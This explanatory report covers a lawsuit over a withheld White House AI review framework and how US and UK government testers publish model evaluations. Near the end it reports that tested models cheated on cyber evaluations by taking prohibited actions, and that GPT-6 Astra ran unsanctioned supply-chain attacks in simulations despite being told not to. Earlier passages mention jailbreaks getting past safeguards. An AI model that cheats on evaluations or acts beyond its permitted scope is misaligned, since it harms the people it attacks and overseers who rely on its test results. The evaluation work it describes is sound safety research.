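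An official may also have classified the document after Protect Democracy asked for it. Section 1.7(d) of Executive Order 13526 permits this if the government has not officially released the information to the public, and a private briefing for companies is not a public release. An official must review each document individually, and the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official must take part in the decision or direct it. If officials followed this procedure, late classification would not defeat the government's case. But it would invite suspicion, because the order also forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection.

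According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The order's three classification levels refer to "damage" (Confidential), "serious damage" (Secret) and "exceptionally grave damage" (Top Secret). Its wording matches none of these exactly, so it is unclear which level ONCD is claiming. A sworn statement giving the level, the date and the official responsible would clear this up.

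The same questions apply to the 28 messages, most of which are emails to AI companies. Officials may send classified text only over approved systems, so if they sent these messages to ordinary company addresses, they probably did not consider them classified at the time.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group "does not seek classified information" and that the benchmark and the thresholds are not part of its request. This concession made the request look modest when the framework seemed to be unclassified. But it could hurt the group if the judge accepts that the whole framework is properly classified, because the request would then exclude all of it.

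### Does a cybersecurity statute cover a rules document?

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which offers companies confidentiality and protection from lawsuits to encourage them to report threats. The Act names Exemption 3, so it clearly counts as a secrecy statute, but the parties dispute what it covers.

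Section 105(d)(3) requires agencies to withhold any "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" shared with the federal government under the Act. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as an attack method or a security vulnerability. A defensive measure is a technique, device or procedure applied to an information system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat.

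The framework fits this language poorly. The provision covers information that companies send to the government, but the framework is a government document that officials took to companies. The steps for submitting a model for review do not describe an attack, and most of them do not defend any particular system. The government could argue that some passages repeat security procedures that developers suggested, such as a way of logging access to a model. That argument would at most justify removing those passages.

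The information in the partner messages did at least go from companies to the government, since ONCD says the names come from customer lists that companies submitted. But a bank's name is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure.

Exemption 3 often supports Exemption 1 in national security cases. In a 2025 decision on intelligence records summarised by the Department of Justice (2025), an agency relied on classification and a statute protecting intelligence sources and methods. The court found that both claims depended on the same question. The 2015 Act is much narrower than that statute, so in the lawsuit for the framework's text the government could win on Exemption 1 and still lose on Exemption 3.

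The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. Expiry would make little difference to the suit, because the Act still protects information that companies shared before it lapses, and the newest withheld message dates from 17 September.

### Are trusted partners' names commercial information?

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person" and privileged or confidential, according to the Department of Justice guide to the Act. A company counts as a person. Customer lists are commercial information, but they are unlikely to be trade secrets under the definition used by the federal appeals court in Washington, which requires a direct link to the process of making a product, as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial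 or financial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

An AI company's list of customers for an unreleased model would usually pass this test, so the partners' names are the best-supported part of the refusal. A partner that has announced its own access is an exception, because that access is already public.

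The claim is weaker for the rest of the 46 pages. Approving a partner is the government's own decision, not information it obtained from a company. Even with the partners' names blacked out, the messages could still show which office approved partners, how many it approved, which developers it wrote to and whether it attached conditions. Those details bear on Protect Democracy's concern that officials could use access to reward favourites. The government has given no separate commercial reason for withholding them.

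### Can a finished rule count as internal advice?

Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit. ONCD claims privileges under this exemption for deliberations before a decision, legal advice and communications with the president.

The government can easily justify withholding the draft executive order. The draft predates the signed order by nine days and, according to the index, includes a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The privileges for deliberation and legal advice exist to protect exchanges like this. Oddly, the agencies offered the draft as their only record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Either they wrote no separate legal analysis or their search missed it, and Protect Democracy can challenge the search.

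The framework is harder to withhold as a deliberation, because officials said they had finished it. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court ordered the National Labor Relations Board to release memos explaining its final decisions not to bring cases. The court reasoned that Exemption 5 does not let an agency hide its "working law", the rules and reasons it actually applies. The government can reply that a voluntary framework is not law because it does not bind developers. The appeals court in Washington rejected a similar argument in *Coastal States Gas v. Department of Energy* (1980), where the department called its legal guidance informal but its staff relied on it in practice. If officials follow the framework when a developer submits a model, it probably counts as working law.

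A report by Fortune (2026) slightly supports the government's case. Its sources said that companies met on 4 August, four days after the date on the withheld file, to review the "current draft". If the 31 July text was still a draft, Exemption 5 fits it better. But then a later, final version should exist, and the index doesn't list one.

Showing the text to companies also makes it harder to withhold. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat papers exchanged with Native American tribes as internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. AI developers also have their own interests, and *Klamath* would apply most directly to passages they helped to write. If officials wrote the framework alone and showed it to companies later, the better argument is waiver, the rule that an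 agency gives up a privilege over a document by choosing to share it with outsiders. Sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) say that participants "reviewed" the framework at the White House. The waiver argument could depend on whether officials handed out copies or only summarised the text.

The presidential communications privilege may be the government's best basis for withholding all seven pages. It covers documents that the president or his close advisers sought or received while making decisions. Unlike the deliberative process privilege, it still applies after the decision is made and covers the entire document.

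The administration has claimed this privilege elsewhere. In November it refused to release a memo giving the legal justification for accepting a jet from Qatar, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). An anonymous official called this "standard procedure" for memos that advise the president. In *Council on American-Islamic Relations*, a suit over records on the screening of foreign visitors, the Department of Homeland Security claimed the same privilege for an entire report that an executive order had required.

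Both documents informed or advised officials at the top of government. The framework has a different function, even if the president's advisers approved the text, because it sets out how agencies and companies will deal with each other. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. She found that the privilege did not cover a final directive that had circulated widely within the government, and she criticised governing by "secret law". Fewer officials may have seen the AI framework, but the White House also took it to outside companies.

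### The duty to release separable parts

When an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency has to release whatever it can reasonably separate. ONCD says it cannot separate anything in the 60 pages. That claim is hard to accept for the framework, which probably repeats public terms from Executive Order 14409, such as the 30-day limit.

Executive Order 13526 requires officials to mark each portion of a classified document with its level of classification. If officials marked the framework properly, its markings already show which paragraphs they consider unclassified. Protect Democracy's request also asked the agencies to state what proportion of each document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it.

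In 2016, Congress barred agencies from withholding records under most exemptions unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects. ONCD's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) states that the office's response letters confirm it has considered this harm. A judge can't learn from this confirmation what the harm is. For Exemption 5, the government will have to explain how releasing a finished document would make officials less candid when they write the next one.

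The duty to separate has limits. OSTP's 132 pages counted as a partial release but were almost useless. If the presidential privilege applies, it covers all seven pages, leaving nothing to separate.

### How strong are the harms in the declarations?

Protect Democracy supported its September motion with statements from outsiders who, it argued, could not wait for the records. The statements are relevant to how quickly the government should respond, but not to whether the exemptions apply, because a judge does not weigh the public's interest in a record when applying Exemptions 1, 3, 4 or 5.

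Becker (2026), who wrote *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, is a California state senator whose district includes parts of Silicon Valley. Protect Democracy argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that state legislators had to vote on AI standards, and then see them put into practice, without having read the federal rules. A state could easily duplicate or contradict a framework it hasn't seen. But California's constitution stops legislators from passing most bills from 1 September in even-numbered years, and Protect Democracy filed its suit on that day. The records would have come too late for nearly all of the votes, but not for implementation.

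The investor is Tom Chavez, a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco studio that starts and funds AI and data companies (Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*). According to the memorandum, investors and businesses are making "irreversible commitments" under rules they can't see. A start-up that needs early access to a model may be worth much less if it can't qualify as a trusted partner. But investors often face uncertain rules, and seven pages may not show which start-ups would qualify. The text would be useful to Chavez, but it is less clear that waiting for it does him irreparable harm.

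The software founder, Arthur Rothrock, has the most concrete grievance. He runs Legion LegalTech, which sells AI software to lawyers (Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*). Legion sued the United States on 23 June, eleven days after the directive to Anthropic, and Protect Democracy's account of the shutdown cites Legion's complaint. A business built on someone else's model can lose its product overnight. But Commerce acted under export law, so reading the framework might not help Rothrock predict the next shutdown.

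In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Hendrix (2026) writes as the editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication that covers AI governance. He can report on the framework whenever it appears, so delay harms him less than it harms readers who have decisions to make. His position still fits the legal test best, because FOIA allows expedited processing when there is an urgent need to inform the public, not for financial loss.

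Protect Democracy's own argument that the text could become outdated is at least as strong as any of these. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and officials may apply the framework each time. If a court orders disclosure next year, the public could receive rules that officials have already used on several models and then replaced.

### The government's case

A judge could side with the government because the framework may describe how the government guards a covered model, which would help a foreign intelligence service plan a theft. The partners' names would also give that service a list of targets. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. Judges have little expertise in predicting such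 harms, and courts in Washington generally accept an agency's prediction if it is logical or plausible.

The government may not need to show the judge the documents. In *Cause of Action Institute v. Export-Import Bank of the United States*, the court explained that an agency can win on sworn statements alone if they are reasonably specific, the exemption logically fits, and no contrary evidence or signs of bad faith undermine them. One remark by an anonymous official is weak contrary evidence, and that official may have been wrong about the document's status.

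Developers do not have to give ONCD their customer lists again. If a court made the names public, developers might refuse, and the government would learn less about who is about to receive a powerful model.

This reasoning is persuasive for the partners' names and for any description of how the government secures a model. It is much weaker for the definition of a covered model and the order of steps in a review, because unnamed sources have already described parts of both to reporters.

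### The suit in December, and what a win could reveal

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November, and the framework was still unpublished in early December. In a dispute like this, the government usually asks for judgment based on sworn statements, and the requester contests them. The judge can read the documents in private before deciding, which would be quick for seven pages. An appeal could add a year or more.

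If Protect Democracy wins, the win will most likely be partial. A court could order the release of the framework with its security arrangements and thresholds blacked out, along with the partner messages with the names removed. Outsiders could then read how reviews work, and developers that missed the August briefing could prepare for them. The messages might also show which companies had received approvals and how often, which would partly replace the lists of participants that Protect Democracy gave up in September.

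Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would not receive the NSA's benchmark or the threshold, which it never requested, or any test results. The framework's text would not show whether officials followed it in a particular case.

The terms of GOLD EAGLE may stay unknown as well, because the index lists no record of them. Officials may never have written formal terms. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that in August the government reduced the programme to a sorting stage that feeds an existing system for reporting software flaws. Protect Democracy could ask the judge to order a better search. If officials have revised the framework since the agencies finished their search, Protect Democracy would have to file a new request for the current version.

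## The US testing centre that stopped publishing its results

If the covered-model framework were published, outsiders would learn how a review works but not how any model performed. They have depended on CAISI for results. It began publishing detailed evaluations in 2024 under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing them. CAISI published two more in July, both of Chinese models, and seems to have published none since.

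### What the institute published in 2024

In late 2024 US AISI and its British counterpart tested two American models before release and then published their findings. Newer models have long since surpassed those models' scores, but the reports are still useful examples of how much a government tester can disclose.

One report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release on 22 October and published the report in November. They tested the model's abilities in biology, cyber and software development, as well as its safeguards, and listed the tools it could use and the number of attempts it had. In biology, US AISI used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without extra tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts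 on every kind of question except reading tables, but with tools it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

UK AISI also assessed the model's biology skills but said it was not publishing those findings "at this time", so readers at least knew that unpublished results existed.

The other report, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December. The American testers gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the other models, a lead of four challenges. The report includes a formula for the standard error, which works out at about eight points here, so readers could see that the lead was modest. On the British testers' own challenges, most of them private, o1 did no better than the best comparison model.

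In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release. They also reported that the version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, and they made no claims about other versions.

Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. Two of the agencies behind today's classified benchmark have thus taken part in an unclassified test with published results. The precedent is limited because o1 was solving competition puzzles, and findings on a model that can attack widely used software are more sensitive.

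### The turn to Chinese models

Under the Trump administration, CAISI's published evaluations concentrated on Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had directed CAISI to publish such evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates".

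In December 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, in a less triumphant tone than Lutnick's. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reported that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, an awkward result for American companies.

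### A closer look at the GLM-5.2 report

The best example of CAISI's method is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The 21-page report compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives some of the scores in per cent, with the standard error after each.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
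| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
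| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 98.6 ± 0.8 |

All the models solve nearly every problem on the mathematics test, so their scores barely differ. The gaps are clear on the cyber and software tests, and GLM-5.2 trails on all three.

To combine tests of such different difficulty, CAISI uses item response theory, a method developed for marking exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

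p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. A single score can hide uneven skills, so CAISI has good reason to calculate a separate one for cyber.

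On these scales, GLM-5.2 matched the overall capability of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. It matched the cyber capability of Opus 4.6, which was released only four months earlier.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack but don't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

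CAISI describes its private tests without releasing them. For cyber safeguards, it gives the number of requests and the kinds of activity they covered. For biology, it says only that it used "select sensitive biological queries". Publishing those queries could be hazardous, but CAISI could safely say how many there were. It says the biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is right. A detailed but wrong answer would therefore count against a model as much as a correct one, so outsiders cannot tell how much real danger the result represents. CAISI keeps PortBench private for a different reason, which is to use it as a held-out test.

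An outside laboratory could check much of this, because anyone can download GLM-5.2, several of the tests are public, and CAISI lists its settings and computing budgets. The American models' scores are much harder to check, because CAISI measured those models' capabilities with some safeguards switched off, and the public cannot get those versions.

### The agreements with American developers

CAISI depends on developers for access like that. The texts of its agreements and memoranda with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to be public, so most of what is known about them comes from CAISI's own descriptions. According to the 2024 reports, the agreements at that time also allowed testing after release.

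The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website, doing so in May without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. People familiar with the matter said the White House had ordered the removal, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

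The most important missing term here is who may publish the results. If developers can veto publication, CAISI might be unable to report on American models even with White House approval. Otherwise, the government alone decides. The two institutes published results on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2024, so some developers have accepted publication before, but the memoranda have since changed.

### When publication stopped

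The same Wall Street Journal report, published about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, is the main source for the halt. It says officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented the order. CAISI continued testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman said "the entire administration is working closely together" and praised Cairncross, but gave no reason for the halt.

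On 26 June U.S. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to officials asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He particularly praised its reports on Chinese models because they help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

CAISI then published two more reports. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but cites a share valuation from 17 July, so it probably came out later. The second is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two institutes released on 23 July. Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July.

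In the short Kimi K3 assessment, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes note that the simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to break into. They also scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report had put it at 21.4%. Chance or a difference in settings could explain the gap, and outsiders can ask about it only because both figures are public.

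The June halt was therefore incomplete. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start, or relaxed the instruction after complaints such as Budd's. No public document shows which. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said without qualification that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That fits the period after 12 August, when the institutes last updated the Kimi K3 page, but not July.

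CAISI has continued to publish guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov. It wrote them with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, drawing on its experience of testing frontier models. Developers can use this guidance, but it contains no findings about how particular models behaved.

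The company Scale AI has also published some results itself, after testing about 30 frontier models on the chemistry benchmark it built with CAISI. FedScoop reported that the models answered about half of the questions correctly and that the best reached roughly 67%. The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway.

### What Congress asked in August

In their U.S. Senate letter of 3 August, the five Democratic senators asked what role CAISI would have in decisions about frontier models, and whether independent experts could help with the benchmarking. Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports, removed information about the testing agreements and ousted its directors (Khanna, 2026). He asked for answers by 1 September.

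Khanna was especially concerned that CAISI had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, a subject it was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan. Neither July publication includes such results. But the DeepSeek evaluation of 1 May doesn't either, so CAISI had dropped the subject from its reports before the June halt. The two changes may have different causes. A staff shortage, for example, could explain the missing censorship results but not an order to stop publishing.

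The administration does not seem to have publicly answered the questions from Congress. In November the Associated Press mentioned them without reporting a reply, and the White House did not respond to the AP's own specific questions about the centre.

### Money, leadership and independence

CAISI has had three leaders in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna's letter describes Fall's departure both as a resignation and, citing press reports, as an ousting. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has run the centre on an acting basis since then.

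The centre's budget of $10 million has not grown for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give the centre a permanent basis in law and double its budget. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what it needed. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more money, partly because the experts it needs can earn far more in industry.

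The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. The Associated Press reported that two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, The Information cited a White House official as saying that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross (relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. His office later refused to release the covered-model framework.

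Critics told the Associated Press that political officials could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result. But a civilian centre needs its superiors' permission to publish something they dislike, and they apparently did not give it in June.

The argument for the new arrangement is that it could make CAISI more influential. Supporters told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring prominence and money. The White House official quoted by The Information blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to decision-makers. The argument is serious because a tester that nobody consults cannot prevent much harm, and an adviser inside the White House might persuade a developer to delay a dangerous model. But the public would have to trust that the advice was sound,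 because the same officials would control both the test and what anyone learned about it. As the Federation of American Scientists argues, the covered-model review already has a similar weakness, because the NSA's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it.

OpenAI has lobbied to preserve CAISI and give it more resources. This support suggests that the testers are competent, but it is weaker evidence that they are independent, since a developer may also prefer a tester it knows to an unfamiliar one in the security agencies.

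### Whether a system card can replace the tester's report

A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and testing, published with the model. When CAISI publishes nothing about an American model, a few lines in the system card may be all that customers can read about the government's tests. CAISI's work on Chinese models gives some idea of how much to trust a developer's account.

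V4 Pro was about two months behind American models by DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind in CAISI's tests. DeepSeek could have got its result without misreporting anything, because it chose benchmarks on which its model did well. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly as good at coding as Anthropic's recent models, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Z.ai published no results for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards, which matter most to a security reviewer.

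These were the companies' own tests. A developer summarising a government test would have less room to be selective, but it could still say truthfully that CAISI had tested its model and omit that the testers saw an early version, had only a few days or got past the safeguards. The 2024 reports are valuable largely because the testers included such details themselves.

A system card has one advantage over a report by the testers, who may never see the final version of the model, as with o1 in 2024. In the card, the developer can explain what it changed after the test. The two documents work best together. A developer's summary published alone would be more credible if CAISI could confirm its wording or publish a correction, but whether the current agreements allow that is unknown.

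### Whether the published record is fair to both countries

CAISI has practical reasons to publish more about Chinese models than American ones. It can download open-weight models without permission, so it owes their makers no confidentiality, whereas American developers give it access to unreleased models and could stop. Open-weight models also carry a particular risk, because anyone who runs a copy can remove its safeguards, while a company that runs its model only on its own servers can keep filters in place. A hospital or bank considering GLM-5.2 needs to know about that risk.

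The reports also seem reasonably fair to the models they cover. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, credited the model with low costs, and noted that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

CAISI's choice of which models to evaluate in detail is harder to defend. American models appear in these reports mainly as the standard that Chinese models fail to reach. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. That result shows an American lead over China, but it also raises a safety concern, because the model most capable of attacks in the table is American. CAISI does compare how often some American models refuse harmful requests, but it has published no evaluation of Mythos Preview like its 21-page one of GLM-5.2.

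A buyer who relied on these reports would learn a lot about the flaws of Chinese models but little about those of American ones. For example, the two July reports contain nothing about the jailbreak that led to the June suspension of two Anthropic models.

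## The UK institute that publishes findings but not its tests

Unlike CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still publishes test results for the newest American models. Its 2026 reports name models from Anthropic and OpenAI and include some unfavourable findings. The institute cannot demand access to a model or block its release, and it keeps many of its tests private.

### Access by agreement

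Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving UK AISI early access to their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. At the summit, eleven countries and the leading developers, including Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, as UK AISI recorded the following year.

Separate agreements with individual companies followed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. UK AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The institute has also tried to defeat AI companies' internal monitoring systems, so its access sometimes extends beyond the models.

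The detailed terms of access do not appear to be public, so outsiders don't know how long before release a company must hand over a model, what the institute can do if the model arrives late, or whether a company can stop the institute from publishing a result.

### What the institute promises to publish

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, the UK government gave itself a key role in "providing publicly accountable evaluations". The policy the institute published in February 2024 promised less, limiting publication to part of the results and placing restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The institute also called itself a "secondary check" rather than a regulator, and did not guarantee developers that its feedback was accurate.

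The policy does not cover who sees a draft report or whether a developer can ask for changes. Showing a developer a draft is useful because its engineers can correct errors and point out details that would help an attacker. The British and American institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before a release in 2024. But without a published rule, outsiders can't tell whether a developer may only correct facts or may also soften conclusions.

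The institute has become more open about which models it tests. When it published its first technical results in May 2024, it identified the models only by colours such as Red and Purple, according to Longterm Wiki. It began naming them that November. In February 2026 it also described one of its techniques, an automated method for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems.

### Two reports on Claude Mythos Preview

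The institute's two reports on an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities are the most useful examples of its work. UK AISI published the first, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026. The testers used a "cyber range" called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

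Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. The institute pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

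The second report, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, followed in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

Because the institute published the number of attempts, readers can calculate how strong the evidence of improvement is. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time, so the result on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress by itself. The first completions of Cooling Tower strengthen the case for real improvement.

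The institute also acknowledges that these networks are easy to attack. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alert. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. They concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

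#### Measuring the trend

In the May report, the institute also estimates how quickly cyber capabilities are growing. It uses a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It then fitted an exponential curve to the best models over time:

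H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the initial time horizon, t is the number of months since the start, and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 the institute estimated d at eight months, which means almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

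The task times are less certain, because the institute had timed attempts by experts for just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite was too easy to show the model's limit, even though the testers capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task. They kept the cap low to compare models over time, and acknowledged that it understated what the models could do.

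The institute published its results by token budget, which let outsiders draw their own conclusions without seeing the test. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays an argument by the writer Drew Breunig, who noticed that Mythos Preview kept getting further as the testers used more tokens. Breunig inferred that defenders would have to spend more on finding flaws in their systems than attackers spend on exploiting them.

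### What readers can check and what they cannot

The two reports give a reader enough to judge how strong the evidence is, but not enough to repeat the test.

| Subject | Published | Missing from the two reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Its name, and the fact that the second test used a newer version | What Anthropic changed between versions, and whether any safeguards were off |
| Simulated attack | The number of steps, the goal and the missing defences, with more detail in a separate paper | A copy of the network that others could attack |
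| Attempts | How many there were, the token budget, the average and the range of results | Full records of what the model did |
| Human comparison | The 20-hour estimate | Timings of people attempting the whole attack |
| Anthropic's role | That it gave access to both versions | How long the testers had, and whether Anthropic saw a draft |

Some of the institute's published figures disagree, and outsiders cannot find out why without the missing records. In the institute's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The May report gives three in ten. Mythos Preview's score on expert-level tasks was 73% in April but 68.6% in the GPT-5.5 report. The institute may have repeated some runs or changed the set of tasks. Neither difference changes the overall picture.

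Readers also have to trust the institute to catch cheating by models. In July 2026 it reported that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, by taking a prohibited action or going outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). UK AISI says its staff read through the records behind all its published capability results and know of no successful cheating in them, which is a sensible precaution because a score alone doesn't show whether a model cheated.

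### An unfavourable report on GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is the clearest case of the institute publishing unfavourable findings about a named American model. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build into their systems. Several AI models had recently attacked real targets during cyber evaluations, and the institute wanted to know whether OpenAI's newest model would do the same.

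The testers used other AI models to simulate the entire environment, so GPT-6 Astra could not harm anyone. They also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. When the testers rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

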